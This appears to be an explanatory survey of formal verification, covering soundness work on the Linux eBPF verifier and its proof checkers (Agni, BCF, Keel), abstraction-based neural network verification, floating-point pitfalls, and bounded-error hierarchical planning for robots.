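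No real program could trigger this fault. Every operation ends with a shared step that reconciles the intervals and the known bits, and this step kept the harmful inputs from reaching the next operation. However, Agni then had to analyse each rule together with the shared step, and that step grew more complicated with each release. Checking version 4.14 took about two and a half hours, and version 5.19 took about 36 hours. From version 6.4 onwards, the solver ran for weeks without finishing.

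The kernel developers accepted patches from Shachnai and colleagues that made the six rules sound on their own. Agni could then check the rules and the shared step separately, and it finished checking version 6.8 in under 30 minutes. Agni is now part of the automatic tests for changes to the verifier, and its proofs extend to version 7.1-rc1.

The verifier still produced impossible states for a reason Agni's condition did not cover. Suppose a register is known to hold 15, and the program branches on whether it is at most 10. An older version of the verifier could fail to detect that the "at most 10" branch is impossible and narrow the interval to 0 to 10, while the known bits still gave the value 15. The soundness condition concerns the real values a state represents, and this state represents none, so the condition holds automatically.

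When the verifier tried to reconcile the two, it produced an interval from 15 to 10. It then reset the register to "any value" and went on analysing code that could never run. This could lead the verifier to reject safe programs, though it did not make accepted programs unsafe. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe an outage in which a server restarted, the verifier rejected valid networking programs, and an entire cluster lost its connections.

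Their remedy checks whether any value fits both the interval and the known bits. Testing every number would take too long, so they wrote a function that jumps straight to the next number that fits the known bits. If the interval is 5 to 11 and the bits allow only 4 and 12, the next number after 5 that fits is 12, which is past the end of the interval. The branch is therefore impossible, and the verifier can skip it. The check makes verification about 1.5% slower on average. The jump function, which they verified with Lean and an SMT solver, is now in the main Linux kernel.

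### A safe program that the verifier rejects

Sound rules can still be too coarse. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that stores two stack traces (lists of active function calls) one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. The first call writes at most 800 bytes and returns the number written, $u$. The program stops if the call reports an error, so $u$ lies between 0 and 800. The second call starts writing at position $u$ and may write at most $800-u$ bytes.

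| Quantity | True value | What the verifier knows |
|---|---|---|
| Where the second write starts | $u$ | 0 to 800 |
| Its maximum length | $800-u$ | 0 to 800 |
| The furthest it can reach | 800 | 0 to 1,600 |

The write always fits, but the verifier keeps a separate interval for each register and doesn't record that one is 800 minus the other. It therefore rejects the program because of a spurious counterexample, a write that starts at 800 and is 800 bytes long.

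Splitting the interval for $u$ would not help much. If $u$ lies between $a$ and $b$, the start can be as high as $b$ and the length as high as $800-a$, so the computed end can be as high as $800+(b-a)$. The proof succeeds only if $a=b$, which would require 801 separate cases. An analysis that tracked relations between registers could accept the program, but Cai and colleagues consider such analyses too slow and too complex for the kernel.

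### Letting an outside solver supply the missing fact

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su at ETH Zurich proposed to leave the fast analysis as it is and to ask for a proof only when it fails. Sun presented an early version as *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof for an Enhanced Verifier* (2024). Like CEGAR, it adds precision only where a coarse abstraction has failed. In the later system, called BCF (eBPF Certificate Framework), the refinement works as follows:

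1. The verifier fails to prove a safety condition $C$, such as that a write stays inside its buffer.
2. It traces back through the instructions that affected the relevant registers and records exactly what they computed. It also records the path condition $P$, which says what must be true for the program to reach this point.
3. It pauses and sends the formula $P\land\neg C$ to an ordinary program outside the kernel.
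4. An SMT solver called cvc5 proves that no values can make the formula true, and returns the proof.
5. A checker in the kernel validates the proof, and the verifier continues with the new fact.

For the buffer, leaving out conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, the formula is

$$0\le u\le 800\;\land\;\neg\bigl(u+(800-u)\le 800\bigr).$$

The solver's proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty steps deal with the number conversions. The others show that the sum is 800, substitute 800 for it in the formula, and derive a contradiction.

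As with CompCert's register allocator, the answer is harder to find than to check, so the kernel does not need to trust the solver. In Sun (2025), a set of patches posted to the kernel's *bpf* mailing list, the solver has more than 500,000 lines of code and the checker has about 5,000.

With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 (79%) of the 512 programs it had rejected without it. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the checker validated the largest in under about three seconds.

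The 79% figure applies to this collection of programs and may not apply to the rejections developers usually meet. Alexei Starovoitov, who helps maintain eBPF in Linux, asked why the project's repository held about 1,500 files and noted that many of the failures were similar. Sun answered that there were 1,588 files, many of them compiled from the same source with different settings. He counted two files separately only if the verifier had analysed a different number of instructions or states for each.

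Some of the failures came from ordinary code. In one, a program checked that a copy of a number was at most 499, then used the original to index a table of 501 bytes. The verifier had lost the connection between the two, so it treated 511 as a possible index.

An earlier project, ExoBPF, also attached proofs to eBPF programs, but the proofs became very large and the project ended. BCF avoids most of this overhead by using a proof only where the ordinary analysis fails. A variant called Proof-Carrying BPF produces the proofs at compile time and stores them in the same file as the program, so the kernel doesn't have to wait for a solver.

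### Thirteen bugs in the checker

BCF removed the solver from the trusted computing base but added the checker, which was 5,000 lines of unverified C. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs when they tried to formalise the checker.

| Kind of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Steps that the checker accepted without checking | 1 |
| Unsound proof rules | 6 |
| Missing checks on a rule's inputs | 4 |
| Other memory errors | 2 |

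Some of the unsound rules hold for ordinary integers but not for a computer's fixed-width integers, which wrap around when a result is too large. Cai and colleagues confirmed that a kernel with this checker accepted forged proofs, which could let an unsafe program pass a safety check.

The first kind of bug also affected many valid proofs. In the files used to evaluate BCF, 7.2% of the proof steps were of the kind the checker skipped, and the proof for the 800-byte buffer contains at least one. BCF's benchmarks could not easily have revealed the bug, because their proofs came from a solver designed to produce correct proofs, and a checker that skips a correct step still gives the right answer. To expose the bug, someone has to submit a false proof or try to prove the checker sound.

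Sun argued that the checker would be easier to maintain than the verifier, because its 50 rules are independent and a developer can understand each one separately. This does make the rules easier to review, but a single unsound rule can still be enough to prove anything, as in Atelier B.

### Keel

Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement called Keel, which accepts the same proof format. They first wrote a simple checker as a mathematical function in Lean. The solver claims that no values satisfy a formula $\varphi$. They proved that every conclusion the checker records is true for all values that satisfy $\varphi$. If the last conclusion is "false", no values can satisfy $\varphi$, since "false" is never true.

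The kernel can't run Lean, so the team also wrote the checker in a small subset of C that they defined in Lean. They proved that the C version refines the Lean version, meaning it accepts a proof only if the Lean version does. They also proved that it performs no undefined operations and frees all the memory it allocates.

The Lean checker keeps every formula, while the C checker periodically deletes the formulas it no longer needs and moves the rest together to save space. The abstraction relation therefore requires only that the C checker still has every formula that a later step might use, wherever it is stored. A clean-up changes the C state, but the new state still matches the same Lean state, so the clean-up counts as a stuttering step.

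An attacker could also try to stall the kernel with a proof that takes a very long time to check. Keel sets time and memory allowances in proportion to the size of its input. It deducts from them before each operation whose time or memory use depends on that input, and rejects the proof if either allowance runs out. Cai and colleagues proved that the C code always finishes within these limits.

Keel's theorem, like CompCert's, would hold even if the program rejected every input, so the team also tested which proofs Keel accepts. Of 1,891 stored proofs, Keel accepted all 1,522 that BCF's checker accepted and 16 other valid ones. When the team loaded all 1,588 program files, kernels with Keel and kernels with BCF's checker accepted the same 1,226 (77%). Keel also processed 64 million altered proofs without crashing, hanging or leaking memory, and it rejected the forged ones.

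Keel is also faster on the largest proofs. Most proofs are small and take about 12 or 13 microseconds with either checker, but for the largest 1.4%, the median time is 55 microseconds with Keel, down from 110. Keel stores each formula only once, so it can check whether two formulas are identical by comparing their positions in memory. It uses more memory, with a median of 13 kilobytes instead of 10.

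The C code has about 6,600 lines, and the refinement proof has 52,398. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write both. Adding rules takes much less work, because Keel stores its 164 algebraic rules in a table, each with its own proof. Cai and colleagues added 13 more with 633 lines of Lean, without changing any C function.

### What Keel's users still have to trust

Cai and colleagues list six things that their proof takes for granted.

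| Trusted item | What an error there could do |
|---|---|
| The verifier code that builds the formula | Keel accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement |
| The Lean definition of computer arithmetic | A rule is sound in Lean but wrong on the processor |
| The definition of the C subset | The proved program behaves differently from real C |
| The descriptions of kernel functions | Memory allocation, for example, does something the proof excluded |
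| The program that prints the C code | The printed code differs from the proved code |
| The C compiler | The machine code differs from the printed code |

Users also rely on Lean's own proof checker. AI tools helped to write the proofs and the printer. This matters little for trust in the proofs, because Lean checks every one. Lean does not check the printer, but it is only 268 lines long, so a person can review it. To support their definition of the C subset, Cai and colleagues proved that it agrees with CompCert's formal semantics of C, given the same assumptions about the kernel functions.

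The code that builds the formula is harder to review. Sun's first set of patches changed about 1,400 lines of the verifier, largely to trace instructions and record what they compute. If this code missed an instruction that changes $u$, the solver could produce a valid proof about a different program, and Keel would accept it. Agni would not catch the mistake, because it checks only the rules for intervals and known bits. A compiler in the kernel then translates the accepted program into machine code, and Keel's proof does not cover that step either.

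Another proposal, *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Sun and Su, 2025), is meant to limit the harm from errors in the verifier itself. Its prototype reduces the amount of trusted code by a factor of 4.5, but accepted programs run 1.2% slower on average and are 4.8% larger.

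## Neural networks replaced by smaller ones that bound them

A neural network is a function whose details come from training on examples. It consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so relu(3) is 3 and relu(−3) is 0.

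A tool can analyze a neural network by tracking an interval for each neuron, much as the eBPF verifier tracks one for each register in a program. Exact verification is harder because each ReLU has two cases, so a network with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ combinations to consider. The problem is NP-complete even for simple networks and properties.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, proposed merging neurons to get a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. Let $N(x)$ be the original's output for input $x$, and $\bar N(x)$ the smaller network's. If

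$$N(x)\le\bar N(x)\le c$$

for every input in some region, then $c$ is also an upper bound for the original there. These networks compute their answer in a single pass, so the proof needs only this inequality and no matching of successive steps.

The method assumes that the network has one output, but adding a few neurons can convert many other properties to this form. For example, to prove that output $y_2$ never exceeds output $y_1$, one adds a neuron that computes relu($y_2-y_1$) and proves that its value never rises above 0.

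### Merging and splitting neurons

Raising a neuron's value may raise or lower the network's output, depending on the neuron, so merged neurons must overestimate in some places and underestimate in others. Elboher and colleagues sort the neurons by the sign of their outgoing weights and by whether raising their values raises or lowers the output.

Some neurons fit neither group at first. If a neuron has outgoing weights 3 and −2, the method replaces it with two neurons that compute the same value, one with the weight 3 and the other with −2. It then works back from the output, splitting any neuron that still has mixed effects on the output. The new network computes exactly the same function but may have four times as many neurons.

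Two neurons in the same layer can merge if they agree in both respects.

| Effect of raising the two neurons | Each incoming weight after merging | Each outgoing weight after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the output | The larger of the two | The sum of the two |
| Lowers the output | The smaller of the two | The sum of the two |

Take a network whose input $x$ lies between 0 and 1. It has two neurons, relu($x$) and relu($2x$), with outgoing weights 3 and 1, so its output is

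$$3\,\text{relu}(x)+\text{relu}(2x)=5x.$$

Both outgoing weights are positive, and raising either neuron raises the output. The merged neuron takes the larger incoming weight, 2, and the sum of the outgoing weights, 4. The smaller network computes

$$4\,\text{relu}(2x)=8x.$$

Suppose the output must never exceed 10. The smaller network never exceeds 8, which proves the property for the original. If the limit is 6 instead, a verifier finds a violation at $x=1$, where the smaller network outputs 8. The original outputs 5 there, so the counterexample is spurious, and the tool splits the neuron again. This restores the original network, which satisfies the limit.

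The rule requires the values entering the neurons to be non-negative. ReLU guarantees this in later layers, but the network's inputs may be negative. Suppose $x=-1$ and the two neurons are relu($-x$) and relu($-2x$), with the same outgoing weights as before. The larger incoming weight is −1, so the merged network gives 4, while the original gives 5. Shifting the inputs so that their range starts at 0 avoids this, provided that the merged neuron also takes the larger of the constants the shift introduces.

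In a large network, one merged neuron may stand for dozens, and the tool has to choose which to split off. It runs the spurious counterexample through both networks and measures how much each original neuron differs from its merged replacement, both in its value and in an incoming weight. It multiplies the two differences and splits off the neuron with the highest score. In one of the paper's examples, three neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, the merged neuron has the value 4, and the relevant weights are the same numbers. The scores are 9, 0 and 4, so the tool splits off the first neuron.

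Each split produces a network whose output lies between those of the original and the previous small network. The loop must end, because enough splits restore the original network. SLAM had no such guarantee for C programs.

### The first experiments

Elboher and colleagues added this loop to Marabou, an existing verifier, and tried it on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network had 310 neurons, and each query could run for up to 20 hours. Some queries checked the advice, for example that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away. Others checked robustness, meaning that a small change to the input does not change the advice.

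| | Advice | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 seconds | 15.07 seconds |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 seconds | 0.026 seconds |
| Average neurons in the final network | 385 | 104 |

The medians cover only queries that both versions solved, so they leave out the 88 or more robustness queries on which merging did worse. Someone with two computers could run both versions and take whichever answer came first. The final networks for the advice queries were larger on average than the originals, because the sorting step multiplied the neurons. They were still easier to verify, presumably because many neurons remained merged.

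### Merging neurons by the range of their values

The rule with maxima and minima was designed for ReLU. In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) use a rule that works for any activation function applied to one neuron at a time. They calculate what values each neuron can take for the given inputs. They then remove groups of neurons whose values stay within the same narrow band, and add to the next layer the range of what those neurons could have contributed.

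The calculation is the same for a single neuron. In the earlier example, let $x$ lie between 0.9 and 1. Then relu($x$) also lies between 0.9 and 1, and with its weight of 3 it contributes between 2.7 and 3. Removing it leaves a network that outputs an interval:

$$2x+[2.7,\,3].$$

At $x=1$ this range is 4.7 to 5, which contains the true output, 5. The reduced network bounds the original from both sides, but only for inputs between 0.9 and 1.

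Image networks suit this method because neighbouring pixels often have similar colours, which gives many neurons similar values. On networks that read handwritten digits, Ladner and Althoff kept 5 to 15% of the neurons and still verified every test image. On several networks for small colour photographs, they kept about 10%. The largest network had up to 32,768 neurons in a layer. Verification time fell roughly in proportion to size, and for one digit network, reducing the input image as well cut the average time from 4.59 seconds to 0.78. On an ACAS Xu network, 61% of the neurons remained and the time fell from 7.38 seconds to 4.21.

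Shrinking a network further is easy if the bounds can be arbitrarily loose. An earlier method could reduce the ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons, but Ladner and Althoff point out that its output ranges had a radius of up to $10^{17}$, too wide to prove the required properties.

Ordinary compression gives no bounds. *DeepAbstract* (2020) describes merging two neurons that behave alike on a dataset by keeping one and adding the other's outgoing weight to its own. If we did this in the first example and kept relu($x$), the output would be $4x$, and a limit of 4.5 would appear to hold even though the original network reaches 5. Merging neurons that are more alike produces smaller errors, but a proof still has to account for those errors. According to Ladner and Althoff, 80 to 90% of the neurons remain when this method has to guarantee a bound on its error.

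Pruning, which deletes weights close to 0, has the same limitation. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites work that uses pruned networks to speed up the search for violations. Any violation found in a pruned network needs checking on the original, and finding none does not prove that the original has none.

Building a reduced network takes time, and *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026), which deals with a different type of network, reports that this time can be significant when the network is small. Reusing the reduced network can make up for the time spent building it. Ladner and Althoff's reduced network is valid for every part of the input region they built it for, so a verifier that splits the region into pieces can use the same reduced network for all of them.

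### Explanations and checkable proofs

Reduced networks are especially useful when one question requires many queries. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) look for a set of input features that guarantees a network's answer if they stay fixed while the others vary within given limits. In a small example, a network has three inputs with values 0, 1 and 1. If the last two stay fixed and the first varies between 0 and 1, the score for class 2 stays between 46 and 55 and the score for class 1 between 15 and 22. Fixing the last two inputs therefore guarantees that the network chooses class 2.

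Bassan and colleagues' search tries to drop each feature in turn, so an image with hundreds of pixels needs hundreds of queries. Any set of features that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original, though it may be larger than necessary. The set shrinks as the tool splits the merged neurons again. They report finding smaller explanations in less time than earlier methods with the same guarantee.

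Verifiers can also contain bugs that lead them to accept false claims. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose that the verifier produce two proofs for an independent program to check. One shows that the small network has the property, and the other that the small network covers the original. A direct proof about the original can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and they expect the proof about the small network to be shorter. They left evaluating the design to later work. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to shorten direct proofs by removing unused steps, which reduced their size by 37 to 82% on average.

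### How far this is from language models

Verifiers that keep every neuron have also improved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, from a team led from the University of Illinois, came first. It calculates straight-line bounds for each neuron and splits the problem into cases when these are too loose. CORA, which includes Ladner and Althoff's method, came sixth, but the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

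It is unclear how much merging would add to the best current verifier. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz measured their gain against Marabou, and Ladner and Althoff compared CORA with and without merging. Ladner and Althoff argue that their method can be combined with tools that divide problems into cases, as α,β-CROWN does.

Depth is a problem for both approaches. When the input to a ReLU could be positive or negative, a bound has to cover both cases, which makes it less precise. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this imprecision compounds from layer to layer, often until the final bounds are too loose to be conclusive.

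A typical competition problem concerns one image and one limit on how far its pixels may change. *FAME* (2026), a study of provable explanations, tests its scalability on "complex architectures" with ResNet-2B, a network that classifies images of 32 by 32 pixels. Large language models have billions of weights. α,β-CROWN accepts transformers, the type of network behind these models, but that does not mean it can verify one of that size.

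The original merging rule doesn't carry over directly to transformers either. A transformer multiplies some of its computed values by others, so whether raising one value raises the output can depend on the input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes certifying language models as a fundamental challenge and seeks another approach using automata, which are simpler and better understood models of computation. Ladner and colleagues write that neural network verification in general "remains an open problem".

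### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most proofs about networks treat the weights and values as real numbers, but computers round them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example

$$2^{24}+1-2^{24}.$$

The answer is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which cannot represent $2^{24}+1$ and rounds it to $2^{24}$. The answer also depends on the order of addition, which a graphics processor may change from one run to the next.

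They built neurons that perform such sums and attached them to a network that reads handwritten digits, so that the result could switch the network's behaviour. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another version, running on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

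All ten verifier set-ups that Szász and colleagues tested missed the backdoor that depended on precision. They also missed the hardest of the backdoors that depended on the order of addition, although no environment in the experiment triggered it. Since these networks were sabotaged, the results don't show that ordinary ones fail this badly. Ordinary rounding errors are usually small, and a bound with enough margin can cover them if someone has calculated how large they can get. The danger is greater when the network comes from a supplier who may be hostile.

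*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes proofs that use exact fractions, so a user need not trust the solver's rounding. But the theorem is about the network computed with real numbers, and the deployed network is a different function because it rounds. Szász and colleagues think a practical verifier will need strong assumptions about where the network runs. For example, if the order of operations never changes, the verifier can calculate its bounds in the same order and with the same rounding.

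The competition had a related problem because its earlier rules let counterexamples violate the stated limits slightly, to allow for rounding. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet its limits exactly, and the organisers calculate the output with a fixed version of one program. If the output misses its condition by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still earns points, but the counterexample doesn't count against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the closest cases still depend on how that program rounds.

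### What a bound on outputs says about the world

Even a proof that accounts for rounding may concern a property of little practical importance. Robustness requires a network to give the same answer throughout a small region around one input. It doesn't require the answer to be right, so a network that labels every image "7" is robust. One reason robustness is popular, according to Elboher and colleagues, is that it is easy to state for any network, whereas the ACAS Xu advice properties needed human experts.

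The advice properties are closer to what people care about, but proving them doesn't prove that two aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft move. For a language model, the first obstacle would be writing the property as the formula about numbers that a verifier needs, since a requirement like "Never help anyone build a weapon" is about the meaning of text.

A bound on a network's outputs is more informative as one step in a larger proof. Ladner and Althoff consider a network that controls a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Equations of motion determine how the quadrotor responds to each command, and its new state becomes the network's next input. They aim to prove that the quadrotor settles near a target altitude and stays there.

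After four seconds of simulated flight, they took the set of states the quadrotor could be in, enlarged it by a factor of 1.5, and built a reduced network for that set. This network could replace the original in 60% of the remaining calculations. Whenever the possible states left the enlarged set, the tool went back to the original network until it could use the reduced one again. The calculated range of motion was only slightly wider than with the original network, and it stayed within the target region. The result covers the quadrotor's flight as well as the network's outputs, but it also depends on the equations of motion being right.

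## Planning on a simple robot model with a bounded tracking error

A quadrotor flying through a cluttered room usually can't plan its path fast enough using a full model of its tilt, thrust and speed. Engineers therefore plan a path for something simpler, such as a point that can move in any direction up to a speed limit, and make the quadrotor follow the point. The quadrotor can't follow exactly, because it takes time to change speed, so a path that is safe for the point may still lead the quadrotor into a wall. To show that the plan is safe, engineers have to prove a limit on how far apart the two can get.

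Exact simulation is poorly suited to the quadrotor because dividing its states into bands, as with the water tank, would give $10^{12}$ groups for six variables with 100 bands each. The alternative is to keep real numbers in the simple model and require only that the two models stay close.

### Approximate simulation

Girard, Julius and Pappas (2007), in *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems*, give each state an output, which is the part an engineer wants to compare, such as position. A relation between detailed and simple states is a $\delta$-approximate simulation if it meets two conditions:

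1. Related states have outputs at most $\delta$ apart.
2. Whenever the detailed model takes a step from a related pair, the simple model has a matching step that leads to another related pair.

When $\delta=0$, this is exact simulation. The only change to the transfer theorem is that the simple model must stay more than $\delta$ away from anything bad.

In robot control, the matching is reversed. The planner moves the point, and the robot has to match it. The robot could make other movements, including driving into the wall, but these don't matter if its controller never produces them. *Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) connects the two models with an interface, a rule that turns each command for the simple model into a command for the detailed one.

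To bound the error, they use a simulation function $V(x,z)$, where $x$ is the detailed state and $z$ the simple one. Let $v$ be the simple model's input. The function must satisfy two conditions:

- $V(x,z)$ is at least the distance between the two outputs.
- Whenever $V(x,z)>\gamma(|v|)$, $V$ falls as the detailed system follows the simple one through the interface.

Here $\gamma$ is an increasing function with $\gamma(0)=0$. It follows that the distance between the outputs never exceeds

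$$\max\{V(x_0,z_0),\ \gamma(v_{\max})\},$$

where $x_0$ and $z_0$ are the starting states and $v_{\max}$ is the largest input. To rise above this value, $V$ would have to grow while it was larger than $\gamma(|v|)$, which the second condition rules out.

### A robot that follows a point

Suppose a planner moves a point $z$ along a line at no more than 0.5 m/s, and the robot's position $x$ follows by

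$$x'=5(z-x),$$

where $x'$ is the robot's speed. Take $V=|z-x|$. The gap $e=z-x$ changes at the rate $e'=v-5e$, where $v$ is the point's speed. If $e$ is more than 0.1 m, then $5e$ is more than 0.5, so the gap shrinks whatever the planner does. The same holds when the robot is ahead of the point. Therefore $\gamma(|v|)=|v|/5$, and once the error is within

$$0.5/5=0.1\text{ m},$$

it stays there. No smaller bound would do, because a robot that follows a point moving steadily at 0.5 m/s settles 10 cm behind it.

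The planner can now treat every obstacle as 10 cm larger on all sides. If the point stays outside the enlarged obstacles, the robot stays outside the real ones. If $x$ is the robot's centre, the planner also has to add the robot's radius. Enlarging the obstacles closes any opening narrower than 20 cm, even one that a very small robot could get through. If the planner finds no path because such an opening is closed, the result is a false alarm, like a spurious counterexample.

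A robot that starts 30 cm from the point is outside the bound at first. In the worst case its error after $t$ seconds is $0.1+0.2e^{-5t}$ metres, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms, so after one second it is about 10.1 cm. But the interface first commands a speed of 1.5 m/s, which the motors may not be able to deliver. *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations* (2026) addresses this by also proving that the interface's commands stay within the system's input limits.

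This robot could track the point more closely by adding the point's own speed to its command, so that $x'=v+5(z-x)$. The gap then obeys $e'=-5e$ and shrinks towards zero. Girard and Pappas's general interface for linear systems includes such a term. The term can't always remove the gap, because many machines can't set their speed directly.

For nonlinear systems, simulation functions are much harder to find. Niu, Girard and Scarciotti (2026), in *Approximate Simulation-based Hierarchical Control of Nonlinear Systems*, propose a method and apply it to a voltage converter. They also require that the simple model can reproduce the detailed system's outputs. Safety doesn't depend on this requirement, but without it the planner can miss good solutions. For example, if the simple model is a point limited to 0.5 m/s, the planner can't plan a 1 m/s motion even if the robot could make it.

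### Adding a level

Suppose $x$ is itself only a simplified robot, and a more detailed one follows it by $w'=10(x-w)$. Once $x$ is within 10 cm of $z$, it moves at no more than 0.5 m/s, so $w$ can stay within $0.5/10=0.05$ m of $x$. By the triangle inequality,

$$|w-z|\le|w-x|+|x-z|\le 0.05+0.10=0.15\text{ m}.$$

In general, the bounds of all the levels add up, so each extra level enlarges the obstacles the planner must avoid. This doesn't happen in a chain of exact simulations, where every bound is zero.

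Each bound also has to cover the movements the level above actually makes. If $x$ begins 30 cm from $z$ and starts moving at 1.5 m/s, the 5 cm bound for $w$ does not yet apply.

### Wind in a corridor and a flight indoors

*Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances* (Kurtz, Wensing and Lin, 2020) simulates a robot that must go through a narrow passage to reach a goal. The simple model is a point whose velocity the planner sets directly. In the detailed model, the controller sets only how quickly the acceleration changes, so the robot takes time to respond. The paper calculates an error bound of 0.2258 and plans a path that keeps the point at least that far from the walls. It then adds disturbances that this bound does not allow for.

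| Disturbance | Error bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2258 | Robot stays within the bound and reaches the goal |
| Steady wind | 0.2258 | Robot leaves the bound and hits the walls |
| Steady wind | 0.6767 | Robot stays within the bound and reaches the goal |
| A push every 2.5 seconds | 0.2258 | Robot leaves the bound and hits obstacles |
| A push every 2.5 seconds | 0.678 | Robot stays within the bound and reaches the goal |

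If wind can push the robot at 0.2 m/s, its tracking error can reach $(0.5+0.2)/5=0.14$ m, and the 10 cm margin is too small. As with the water tank's inlet, the original proof is valid for a system without the extra push. Correcting the bound requires knowing how strong the wind can get.

Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021), in *FaSTrack*, include disturbances from the start by treating tracking as a pursuit game. They assume that the point moves and the wind blows in the worst way their limits allow, while the robot responds as well as it can. The tracking error bound is the greatest distance between the robot and the point that can result. It depends only on the robot's state relative to the point, so engineers can compute it before they know where the obstacles are.

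Fridovich-Keil, Herbert and colleagues (2017), in *Planning, Fast and Slow*, tried this on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. The detailed model had six variables, for position and velocity in three dimensions, and the simple models were points with different top speeds. Speed matters a great deal here. Suppose the quadrotor is flying exactly with a point at speed $b$ when the point reverses. If its acceleration is at most $a$, it drifts

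$$\frac{(2b)^2}{2a}=\frac{2b^2}{a}$$

from the point before their speeds match again. The experiment limited the tilt to 0.15 radians, which allows about 1.5 m/s² of horizontal acceleration. The drift is then roughly 0.34 m at 0.5 m/s and four times as much at 1 m/s. The planner therefore used fast points in open space and slower ones, with smaller bounds, near obstacles.

Computing the bounds took 4 minutes and 15 seconds. In simulation, a standard controller let the quadrotor leave the bound near an obstacle, while the controller from the pursuit game kept it inside. In a real flight, the quadrotor stayed well within the bound throughout, even when the bound changed size. This is encouraging, but motion-capture cameras measured the quadrotor's position about 235 times a second during the flight. An aircraft that has to estimate its own position outdoors could have larger errors.

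### Bounds estimated from data

All these bounds require equations for the robot, which engineers often don't have. Engineers can fit a model to recorded data, but *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) warns that the mismatch between a fitted model and the real system is difficult to quantify. It surveys methods that derive guarantees directly from the data, each of which needs some assumption about how the system behaves outside the recorded data.

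Conformal prediction is a statistical method that assumes future runs resemble past ones. Suppose an engineer records 99 runs and notes the largest tracking error in each. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no greater than the 95th smallest of the recorded errors. The method needs no equations, but it allows about one run in 20 to exceed the bound. To lower that rate to one run in a billion, the engineer would have to record almost a billion runs.

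The 95% is an average over possible sets of recordings, and an unlucky set can give a bound that holds less often. "Probably approximately correct" guarantees include this risk as a separate number. For example, if an engineer fixes a margin in advance and 299 independent runs all stay within it, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs under the same conditions would exceed it.

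*Probabilistically-Safe Bipedal Navigation over Uncertain Terrain via Conformal Prediction and Contraction Analysis* (2025) combines data with a model of a walking robot, using conformal prediction to handle uncertain terrain and a tracking controller to handle the difference between the simple model and the full robot. According to the paper, Gaussian processes, another common statistical method, can give overly cautious bounds when data are limited, or underestimate errors if their assumptions about the terrain are wrong.

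Other methods use a limit on how quickly behaviour can change from one state to the next, called a Lipschitz constant, instead of probability. If the error changes by at most 0.2 m for each metre travelled, and every place is within 10 cm of a measured one, the error anywhere is at most 2 cm larger than at the nearest measured place. An oily patch between two measured places could make the assumed limit wrong.

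A system's structure can also help. Samari, Sandberg and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Data to Hierarchical Control*, assume that the system is linear but that its equations are unknown. From one noisy recording, they construct the simple model, the interface and a simulation function $\mathcal S$ that satisfies

$$\mathcal S_{k+1}\le\kappa\mathcal S_k+\rho|\hat u_k|^2+\psi,\qquad 0<\kappa<1.$$

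At each step, $\mathcal S$ is at most a fraction $\kappa$ of its old value plus a term for the simple model's input $\hat u_k$ and a term $\psi$ for disturbances. If the inputs never exceed $\hat u_{\max}$, $\mathcal S$ never exceeds its starting value by more than $(\rho\hat u_{\max}^2+\psi)/(1-\kappa)$. This guarantee involves no probability and covers every disturbance up to a chosen size, both in the recording and later. But the engineer has to choose that size, and the paper suggests using "physical insight". *Data-Driven Model Order Reduction of Nonlinear Systems with Noisy Data* (Johansson and Lavaei, 2025) applies the same general approach to nonlinear systems, including a circuit with 20 state variables.

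### Why a measured error doesn't close the gap to reality

Unlike an error calculated from a model, an error measured on the real robot includes the effects of friction, delays and anything else the equations omit. In *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025), a planner chooses footholds for a four-legged robot and a tracker aims the feet at them. The average error was about 3.7 cm in simulation and 5.3 cm on the real robot, so a margin based on the simulation would have been too small.

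The real measurement is still an average over the tests performed, so it does not give an upper bound on the error. Errors were larger when the robot jumped a 1.3 m gap, because its position estimate got worse during the longer flight. Tests of only shorter jumps would not have measured this increase.

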